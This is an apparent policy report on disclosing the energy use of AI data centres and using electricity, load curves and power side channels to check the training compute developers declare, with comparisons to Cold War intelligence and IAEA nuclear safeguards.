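The directive requires operators to publish their information, apart from trade secrets. But in 2024 the Commission adopted a regulation setting out the details of the database, which treats the figures for individual sites as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres", so the public sees only totals and averages.

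In April 2026, *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had secured this clause. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* found that the Commission had copied the clause from the amendment the two had proposed. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* reported that a third group, Video Games Europe, had also lobbied for the change.

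IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret* reports that Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, concluded that the clause violates EU law because it covers everything instead of requiring officials to decide case by case what deserves protection. Computing's *EU bowed to Big Tech lobbying to keep datacentre impact secret* reports that other lawyers see a possible breach of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

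Operators have a commercial interest in secrecy, because a rival who could follow a site's electricity use from year to year could estimate how quickly the owner was adding chips. But Microsoft has weakened the case for blanket secrecy by publishing water and power figures for individual data centres in its 2026 environmental report, which Axios covered in July. However, a company that chooses what to publish can leave out its most sensitive sites.

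Residents have the most to lose from the clause, because the effects of data centres are concentrated in a few places. Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that data centres will use perhaps 3% to 4% of the world's electricity by 2030, but that their share of local demand can reach 42% in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin. A resident of Dublin can learn very little about local demand from a national average. Officials can still see the figures for each site, so the clause would not hamper a safety regulator with access to the database.

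In May a group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. The Commission was already revising the regulation and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

### Compulsory reporting in the United States

National figures for the United States are estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) of electricity in 2023, 4.4% of the country's total, and projected that they would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, already runs compulsory surveys of power companies. If it surveyed data centres the same way, it could replace these estimates with meter readings.

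California has gone further than the federal government on emissions. Its law SB 253 requires companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, beginning in November 2026. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its own gas turbines, and Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*, reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had never disclosed their emissions and would have to begin under this law.

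The emissions in those first reports may be surprisingly small. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, and emissions from a rented cloud service usually fall under Scope 3, which covers suppliers and customers. California's statute doesn't require Scope 3 reporting until 2027. It also requires totals for the whole company, so readers won't be able to separate emissions from training, use and offices.

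### The UN initiative and the report behind it

In a speech at London Climate Action Week on 23 June 2026, António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which calls on AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to run every data centre on renewable power by 2030. The power request is much harder to meet than the disclosure request. Renewables supply about 27% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide and coal about 30%, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in St. John (2026), *‘It is time to come clean’*.

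Participation is voluntary, and Guterres announced no new regulation, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). United Nations University says one aim is to make impacts comparable across companies, but companies share no reporting standard that would allow this. Guterres can press the matter as secretary-general only until his term ends in December 2026, according to E&E News' *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*.

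The idea came from UNU-INWEH's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a report that the university's water institute had published three weeks earlier. It estimates that data centres used 448 TWh of electricity in 2025, which would rank them eleventh among countries, and projects 945 TWh for 2030. Generating that much in 2030 would emit 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a UN press release, the water footprint in 2030 would equal the basic domestic water needs of the 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, and the land footprint would exceed 14,500 square kilometres.

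These numbers cover all data centres, including those that stream films and store email, although the press release attributes them to data centres "powering artificial intelligence". The 945 TWh figure equals the IEA's central projection for all data centres. The carbon figure implies about 0.42 tonnes per MWh, close to the rate for GPT-3. If companies met the 2030 target by buying certificates, they could report market-based emissions near zero for the same electricity.

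No large AI company appears to have made a formal commitment under the initiative by mid-November 2026. The closest response came before the launch, when Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint and that she would like a single standard.

A separate appeal in November, the Antalya AI Pledge, did little better. Turkey, which hosted the COP31 climate summit, launched it with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026) reports that signatories promise, among other things, to support reporting of AI's footprint by standard methods. The pledge began with 90 endorsements, but only nine came from countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign, according to The Korea Times' *COP31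 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026). Amazon declined to comment, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond to requests. Companies can sign until the end of 2027. Climate campaigners said the pledge would work only if the big American companies joined and it became mandatory.

### A duty to disclose above 10^23 FLOP

Bahi and colleagues propose requiring developers to disclose the energy used in pretraining whenever a run takes more than 10^23 FLOP. They chose the threshold themselves and present it as a proposal for regulators in the EU and the United States. They argue that a developer can calculate compute from its training logs, that the requirement wouldn't expose a model's architecture, and that the threshold would exempt the many small research experiments.

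Training at the threshold of 10^23 FLOP uses a modest amount of energy. At the rate of DeepSeek's V3, it takes about 60 MWh for the chips and 150 MWh for the whole building. On the older chips that OpenAI used for GPT-3, it took roughly 400 MWh. Because the energy used at a given FLOP threshold depends on the hardware, a threshold in megawatt-hours would be more logical for a purely environmental purpose, but the AI Act already uses FLOP. In Europe, providers already have to document energy use for most of the models that would be covered, so the main gain would be disclosure without waiting for a request.

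Many training runs just under the reporting threshold could together use more energy than one run above it, and a reporting requirement limited to pretraining would leave out experiments and reinforcement learning.

Under the second part of the proposal, operators of services that handle more than 10 million queries a day would report total energy, emissions and PUE every quarter. At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a typical text prompt, a service at this threshold would use 876 MWh a year, about six times as much as a training run at the other threshold on V3's hardware.

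### What companies publish by choice

Google's figure, from a technical paper of August 2025, is unusually thorough because it covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve, and the building's overhead. Google also reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt. The carbon figure is market-based. At the American grid average used in the GPT-3 estimate, the same electricity would cause about 0.1 grams of emissions.

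Mistral, a French developer, published a life cycle analysis that includes the manufacture of its hardware. It reported emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training its Mistral Large 2 model and 18 months of use. For one response of 400 tokens, it reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water. Mistral and Google counted different things, so readers cannot conclude from their figures that Mistral's service is 38 times as polluting as Google's.

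OpenAI has published less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what counted as a query or how OpenAI had measured the energy use.

The large cloud companies publish annual environmental reports, which differ widely in detail. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked Meta first for transparency, Google and Microsoft roughly equal behind it, and Amazon last, partly because Amazon doesn't publish its total electricity use. Meta is the only one of the four to report the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times the water used at Meta's data centres, so the other companies' water figures may leave out most of the total.

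International encouragement has so far produced little comparable information. Eighteen of the first 20 organisations to answer the OECD's questionnaire for the Hiroshima Process mentioned energy or the environment, according to Tanner and colleagues, but the questionnaire largely lets each organisation choose its own measures.

### Energy spent on use

Some estimates attribute 80% to 90% of AI computing to using models rather than training them. If they are right, even a perfect account of training would miss most of the electricity, which supports Le Goff's objection that the AI Act largely neglects use.

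European law already covers some of this. The documentation form calls for a benchmark of the computation a model needs in use, but that covers a standard task and doesn't show how often people run it. Reporting under the Energy Efficiency Directive includes all the electricity a site draws, whatever the computers are doing, but those totals aren't broken down by model.

Multiplying a published per-query figure by the number of queries doesn't give a reliable total either. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is a median, the middle value when all prompts are ranked by energy use. Suppose 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and 10 long ones use 3 Wh each. Multiplying the median of 0.2 Wh by 100 prompts gives 20 Wh, but the actual total is 48 Wh.

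Garland and Heneghan modelled this effect for Australian universities. In their model, the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. They also included the repeated calls to models and tools that an AI agent can make in response to a single visible prompt. Multiplying the electricity used by a typical query by the number of queries underestimated the total by a factor of about 3.4 at present usage and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. These figures depend on assumptions about hardware and users that only the companies could check.

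A yearly total for each service would avoid the problem, because the operator could add up the electricity used by the servers that run it. Bahi and colleagues propose something similar for large services. The operator would need a rule for dividing the electricity of shared servers between services, but cloud companies already make similar divisions when they bill customers. Open models are harder to cover, because once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot know how much electricity other people use to run it.

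## What energy use reveals about AI training

A site's total electricity use is enough for environmental accounting. A safety official would want to estimate from it how much compute was used, then compare that estimate with what the developer declared. The calculation is simple, but it requires some numbers that aren't on an electricity bill.

### From electricity to compute

compute = site energy ÷ PUE × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation

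A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, so a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.

Dividing a site's total energy use by its power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the energy that reached the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) cites a proposed default PUE of 1.10 for the largest cloud companies, compared with the EU average of 1.36. An official who knew only that a site's PUE was between these two values would misestimate its computing energy by at most about a quarter.

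Peak FLOP per joule is the equipment's maximum speed divided by its rated power. Nvidia lists its H100 chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely. The chip's rated power is 700 watts, so its 16-bit peak is about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Including the rest of the server raises the power to 1.28 kW per chip and lowers the peak to 7.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The official therefore has to know which chips the site contains and which number format the developer used.

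Servers also tend to draw less than their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises an experiment by Latif and colleagues (2024), who trained an image classifier and a language model on an eight-chip H100 server rated at 10.2 kW. The server drew at most about 8.4 kW. Because the formula assumes rated power, it would underestimate the compute done per metered kilowatt-hour on that server by almost a fifth.

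Utilisation varies most. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and programming. About 50% is common in training. Utilisation falls when chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and a waiting chip still draws power. The figure also depends on what counts as a calculation. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is faster than retrieving the stored result, so a FLOP threshold has to specify whether the repeats count.

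"Utilisation" also has a different meaning, which can cause confusion. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that AI puts on power systems, says that utilisation in training often approaches 80%, apparently referring to how busy the chips are. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still do only 40% of the calculations it could do at its peak rate.

### A worked example from Llama 3.1

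Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. According to its model card, a fact sheet that accompanies a model, training took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which are now old, at 700 watts per chip. That comes to 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or thousand MWh). The technology site Notebookcheck gives the compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out to about 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule of rated chip energy.

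The figures are reasonably consistent. According to the card, Meta trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the chip-hours gives an average of 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* reports speeds of 380 to 430 trillion, or 38% to 43% of peak, from a talk by a Meta engineer. The card's hours probably include time lost to failures and restarts, which would explain the lower average.

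However, Notebookcheck wrongly attributes 39.3 million chip-hours to the 405B model. The model card gives that number as the total for three models of different sizes. An official who used it would overestimate the 405B model's training energy by 27%.

The card also describes its power figure as "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is the chip's own rating. The 21.6 GWh therefore appears to exclude the energy used by the rest of the servers and the building. With the server rating above and a PUE of 1.10, the total would be about 43 GWh.

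At the card's rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 GWh, or 57 hours at 100 MW. Servers and cooling raise the total to 11.4 GWh, or just under five days at the same power.

### Testing the invented declaration

The hypothetical developer's site can draw 100 MW, so it can use at most 876 GWh in a year. On the hardware Meta used, the declared run of 10^25 FLOP would use 1.3% of that. If the run took 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead, it would use 3.9%. If the declared figure was correct but the developer also carried out twenty undeclared runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, all the runs together would use about 14%.

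In all these cases, more than 85% of the electricity remains for other work, so the official can't tell from the annual total whether the developer understated one run's energy use or left out twenty runs.

The calculation can expose an impossible declaration. If the meter recorded only 1 GWh all year, the site can't have performed 10^25 FLOP on H100s. Either the declared compute is wrong or the run took place somewhere else.

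Energy use can help check a developer's declared compute only if the energy figure comes from a meter. The EU AI Act allows developers to derive the figure from compute instead. An official who converted that figure back into compute would get the developer's declared number again, even if it was false. A reading from the electricity supplier would be independent of what the developer declared.

### The same calculation for current chips

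Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from the generation after the H100, draws about 120 kW. Its peak speed is about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The table combines these speeds with plausible low and high values for the other factors, assuming a site draws 100 MW all year and uses all of it for AI.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
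| PUE | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 1.5 × 10^12 (16-bit) | 3.0 × 10^12 (8-bit) |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Compute in a year | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Energy for 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 GWh | 2.0 GWh |
| Time for 10^25 FLOP at 100 MW | 84 hours | 20 hours |

The same electricity could therefore support about 100 to 430 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The number format alone accounts for half of this fourfold range. An official who knew the format and the chips could narrow the range considerably, but would still have to estimate utilisation.

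Newer hardware raises the upper end of the compute estimate. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips draws between 190 and 230 kW. Nvidia lists the rack's peak training speed in 4-bit arithmetic as about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that power draw, this is more than 10^13 FLOP per joule. A developer that could train a whole model in that format at 50% utilisation would get about four times as much compute from the site as in the high estimate. To set a reliable upper limit, an official would have to assume the most efficient hardware and format the site might have, and revise that assumption with each generation of chips.

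A ceiling is most useful for ruling out small sites. At the high estimate, a site would have to average about 230 kW for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 2.3 MW to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's frontier AI law. The EU data-centre register's threshold is 500 kW of computing equipment, so a site just below it could perform up to about twice 10^25 FLOP in a year.

### What else uses the electricity

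Epoch AI estimates that final training runs of released models used a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It put the company's total spending on compute that year at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for running models for users. The split is approximate because Epoch worked from press reports of OpenAI's spending and its own estimates of individual runs.

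Llopis-Garcia calculates a carbon footprint per million tokens that includes running the model, the hardware, the building and the disclosed final training runs. Counting all model development instead of only the final training runs raises the footprint of a medium-sized model to between 1.5 and 2.9 times the original.

If most of a site's electricity doesn't go into declared runs, that isn't evidence of a false declaration. The proportions vary too much for the official to judge a developer by comparing it with a typical one. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent less than a third of its 2024 compute budget on serving users, whereas other estimates put the use of models at 80% to 90% of AI computing. Both may be right, since they cover different companies and years and Epoch's is in dollars. A developer preparing a new model might also switch a site from experiments in spring to serving customers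 in autumn.

### Monthly totals and load curves

Monthly electricity totals add information about when training took place. A 100 MW site uses up to 73 GWh in an average month. On current chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would account for 3% to 11% of that, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change in demand. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take all of the site's computing capacity for 3 to 11 months. If a developer declared such a run from January to June but the site was nearly idle in March, an official would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

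A load curve shows how a site's power draw changes over time. Hourly readings can help separate training from serving users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as thousands of chips running at or near their rated power for days or months, much like a large factory. Serving users is more irregular, because the load depends on when people send requests, and the operator can't postpone them. But a company that fills quiet hours with experiments could also have a flat load curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a large training run took place.

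Readings taken every second or faster can show changes in power draw that a billing meter recording consumption every half hour would average away. Meta reports in its technical paper on Llama 3, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that tens of thousands of chips could raise or lower their power draw at the same time, for instance while they all waited for a checkpoint. This could change the site's load almost instantly by tens of megawatts.

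### Measurements of training and serving

When a model serves users, the chips process text but do not compute corrections or adjust the model's parameters, as they do in training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* measured the power use of chips, servers and racks in cloud data centres and found that serving has distinct phases for reading a prompt and generating an answer.

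Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether these differences are enough to identify what a chip is doing. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 traces, each five seconds long, at ten million readings per second. During the recordings, the chip trained or ran one of 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, or performed one of 25 non-AI workloads, including sitting idle. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from a trace whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data.

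That is strong evidence that the difference is measurable on one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test other hardware, and frontier developers train much larger models on thousands of chips. The 97% figure also applies only to ordinary workloads, and accuracy can fall when an operator tries to disguise them.

Even 3% is a high error rate for a large site. If the errors fell evenly on every kind of work, 10,000 chips that only served users would produce about 300 wrong labels in each five-second period. An inspector would need to look for agreement among many chips over a longer time. Someone would also have to fit a probe inside the data centre, which is a much bigger demand than asking for electricity bills.

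*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power (2026)* examines whether metering a whole site's power could be enough to detect training. Training repeats similar steps at a fairly regular pace, so the method looks for a rhythm in the power draw and follows it as the pace drifts. Real measurements weren't available, so the data come from a mathematical model of a site with one dominant workload and several smaller training jobs in the background. The results can show that detection is possible if real sites behave like the model, but not how accurate it would be at a working data centre.

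Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and serving too coarse to verify most of the rules that states might want. Developers increasingly use models to generate data for training other models, and this work is computationally the same as serving users. Reinforcement learning also involves this kind of computation, because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before training can adjust it. Even a perfect classifier could therefore label much of a training programme as serving.

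### Estimating a site's power from outside

Analysts can estimate a data centre's power capacity without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI does this for large AI data centres, using satellite images, permits and company announcements. AI chips give off so much heat that big sites usually have cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch's analysts identify the type of equipment, count and measure the fans, and calculate how much heat the site could remove. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so they can estimate its power capacity from that. They can also check the estimate against permits for gas turbines or backup generators.

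These estimates are useful for following construction and for spotting implausible company accounts of a site. They are less reliable as a measure of electricity use, because a photograph doesn't show how fast the fans turn or how much of the cooling capacity is spare, and a finished building may still be waiting for chips. If an estimate of average power could be 30% too high or too low, the fourfold range for current chips would widen to nearly eightfold.

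Baker and colleagues also point out that electricity is only partly specific to AI. Large AI data centres use an unusual amount of power for their size, and many have their own substation or stand beside a power plant. But power lines can carry electricity a long way, so it may be difficult to trace a power plant's output to every customer. The researchers think it is better to account for AI chips, because they have fewer other uses.

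### The Urals power grid

American intelligence officers faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing for nuclear weapons. Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The output of such a plant is proportional to the electricity it consumes.

Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves estimated that electricity. Reeves had previously controlled the Boston area's power supply. In August 1958 he showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room, published in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A board on the wall showed the region's power stations, substations and transmission lines, but a censor had covered the names and meters.

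Reeves identified one hydroelectric station by how its lines connected, then worked outwards. He drew on about a hundred references in Soviet newspapers and technical journals, reports from foreign delegations and returned prisoners of war, and photographs from high-altitude balloons. A commemorative book gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. When he measured that distance along the railway, he arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of an enrichment plant.

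In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site three months later, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his estimate was only about 10% too high.

Estimating uranium production from electricity use was much harder. Bukharin reports in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants but was very uncertain about their efficiency, and therefore about how much they produced. Agents and aircraft outside the plants couldn't supply the technical details that analysts needed.

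The analysts also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning them. A pilot plant opened in 1957 at Novouralsk, the city the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk, where Reeves was about to estimate the power supply. A full industrial plant was operating there by 1964. In an estimate that year, American intelligence analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

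Centrifuges need only a few per cent of the electricity that diffusion uses for the same amount of enrichment, so Reeves's estimate of the power could be nearly perfect and still lead to the wrong amount of uranium. Similarly, an official who knew a data centre's electricity use to within 10% could still misjudge how much calculation it did if the owner had installed chips that did four times as much per joule.

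### Finding a site without knowing its purpose

Electricity use is better evidence that a large site exists than of what the site does. A 100 MW data centre running all year uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, and its supplier will know about the connection. If suppliers gave an international body a list of large connections, it could compare them with the sites that states had declared. An unexplained 100 MW load would justify an inquiry, although the site might be a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a data centre for streaming video.

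Reeves found such a load at an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, north of the enrichment plant, which he estimated used up to 100 MW. The U-2 photographs confirmed his description of its substations, and the complex turned out to be a Soviet site for building and storing nuclear weapons. According to Bukharin, the United States knew of the complex by 1959 but didn't learn its purpose until later.

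Even an official who knows that a site is training AI models can't infer the models' capabilities from the site's electricity use. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1-Zero more than quadrupled the model's score on a mathematics competition. Assuming the servers drew their rated power and the data center had a power usage effectiveness of 1.36, that training used roughly 175 MWh. A 100 MW site running at full power uses that much in less than two hours, and it is 0.02% of what the site can use in a year.

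## How nuclear reporting and inspection work

IAEA inspectors base their work on nuclear material, which they can weigh. A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state that makes its own material needs specialised plants and a supply of uranium. Electricity use was a poor guide to how much uranium the Soviet Union enriched, as it is to what a data centre has trained.

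Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3–5% for power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel. Safeguards cover the material at each of these stages.

### From the Statute to the standard agreement

The IAEA's 1957 Statute let the agency apply safeguards but required few states to accept them. Inspectors checked projects that the agency had assisted, or a particular reactor or shipment when the buyer and seller asked. A state could open one reactor to inspection and keep another closed. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), still have agreements that cover only certain facilities and materials.

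The NPT does not allow such partial coverage for parties without nuclear weapons. Article III requires safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material. Each state negotiates its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The treaty allows 18 months from the start of negotiations for the agreement to enter into force, but North Korea's took effect more than six years after the country joined the treaty.

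A committee of about fifty states settled the standard terms in 1970 and 1971. They appear in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors need to show only that they can't account for the material, not that the state is building a bomb.

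West Germany and Japan had feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear industries or leak their secrets, and INFCIRC/153 makes several concessions to such worries. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state may turn down individual inspectors. Full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough for fuel or enrichment, so they don't cover mines and ore mills. A state can exempt small amounts of material from safeguards, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. It can also withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor.

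### Design information and accounts

Before any nuclear material enters a facility, the state has to give the IAEA a description of the facility that covers its location, purpose, capacity and layout, the route the material will take through it, and how the operator will measure the material. Inspectors can visit to check that the facility matches the description. The agency then divides the facility into material balance areas, with boundaries where the operator can measure all the material that enters or leaves. It also chooses where to take its own measurements and install cameras.

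Originally, governments normally had to provide this information at least 180 days before a facility received its first nuclear material. After 1991, the agency began asking for it as soon as a government decides to build a facility. According to the IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't follow the newer rule.

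The state begins its accounts with an initial report on all the material the agreement covers. It then reports each month's changes in each material balance area within 30 days of the end of that month. When the operator takes stock, the state has 30 days to send a balance comparing the measured stock with the books. It must also report without delay if an unusual incident may have caused a loss above an agreed limit.

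### Significant quantities and missing material

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making one nuclear explosive. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but some weapons experts consider them too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

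Material unaccounted for is the difference between what the books say a plant should contain and what the operator measures there. The table shows an invented plant that makes plutonium fuel:

| Plutonium at the plant | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Stock measured on 1 January | 100 |
| Received during the year | 500 |
| Shipped during the year | 480 |
| Stock expected on 31 December | 120 |
| Stock measured on 31 December | 117 |
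| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

A plant that receives 500 kg of plutonium may find 3 kg missing even if nobody took any, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If the standard deviation of the whole balance is 0.5% of the plutonium received, or 2.5 kg, inspectors have to set the alarm at about 4.1 kg to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has been taken. A gap of 3 kg wouldn't trigger the alarm. If someone took a significant quantity of 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 94% of the time.

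At a plant ten times as large, with the same percentage error, the standard deviation would be 25 kg and the alarm would have to be set at 41 kg. Taking 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 9%. The agency can demand more frequent balances, so that less material passes through between stocktakings. It also relies on seals, cameras and continuous measuring instruments, which can reveal a removal too small to stand out in the accounts.

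An operator could also falsify its records. If the plant secretly removed 8 kg and recorded shipments of 488 kg instead of 480, the gap would still be 3 kg. But the plant that received the shipments would report 480 kg, and the agency compares the two reports. The fraud would work only if the receiving plant joined in, or if inspectors could not check the transfer.

### Inspections

Inspectors checking the initial report may go anywhere that report lists nuclear material. Once the agency and the state agree on the details for each plant, routine inspections cover only the records and certain "strategic points". Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count and weigh containers, take samples, calibrate instruments and check that seals are intact.

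How often inspectors visit depends partly on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA, 2025). For the low-enriched uranium in fresh power-reactor fuel, the usual goal is a year.

If the agency thinks it lacks information, it can ask for a special inspection at other places. The state has to agree, but the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay if the matter is "essential and urgent". The agency has hardly ever used this procedure. Romania requested a special inspection in 1992 to clarify activities under its fallen dictatorship, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

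### The yearly conclusion and referral

Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, IAEA analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results and other sources, including satellite images, trade data and scientific publications.

For a state with only the standard agreement, the most the agency can conclude is that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The agency can draw the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, only if the state also has an Additional Protocol in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements. The agency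 drew no conclusion for states that still use an outdated short agreement meant for countries with very little nuclear material.

If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that a state hasn't diverted material, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's assistance or suspend the state's privileges as a member. The IAEA cannot impose economic sanctions, so enforcement depends heavily on what the major powers want (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

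### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had been an NPT party since 1969. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and found it in place. In other buildings at the same centre, and at undeclared sites elsewhere, thousands of people were working on enrichment and weapon design.

The Security Council gave inspectors far wider access in April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had been building calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and then abandoned the method as inefficient, so few foreign analysts expected Iraq to use it. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks taking the equipment away, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

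The inspectors at Tuwaitha had counted the safeguarded stock correctly. But they had no right to enter the next building during a routine inspection, and they had little information that would have justified asking for a special inspection. Iraq didn't need to take uranium from the safeguarded stock because it could use uranium from its own mine.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors visited only about every six months, so they might have discovered the loss too late. The Gulf War stopped the programme before Iraq could finish a weapon.

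### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. In its initial report the following month, the country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams, far below a significant quantity.

Inspectors wiped surfaces at North Korea's reprocessing plant with cloths and took samples of plutonium and waste. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year and about 9% after two. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium it presented also did not match the waste, which suggested that it had produced more than it had presented.

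The agency could show that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, its inspectors wanted to examine two apparent nuclear waste sites that American satellite images had revealed. North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993 and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. In April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

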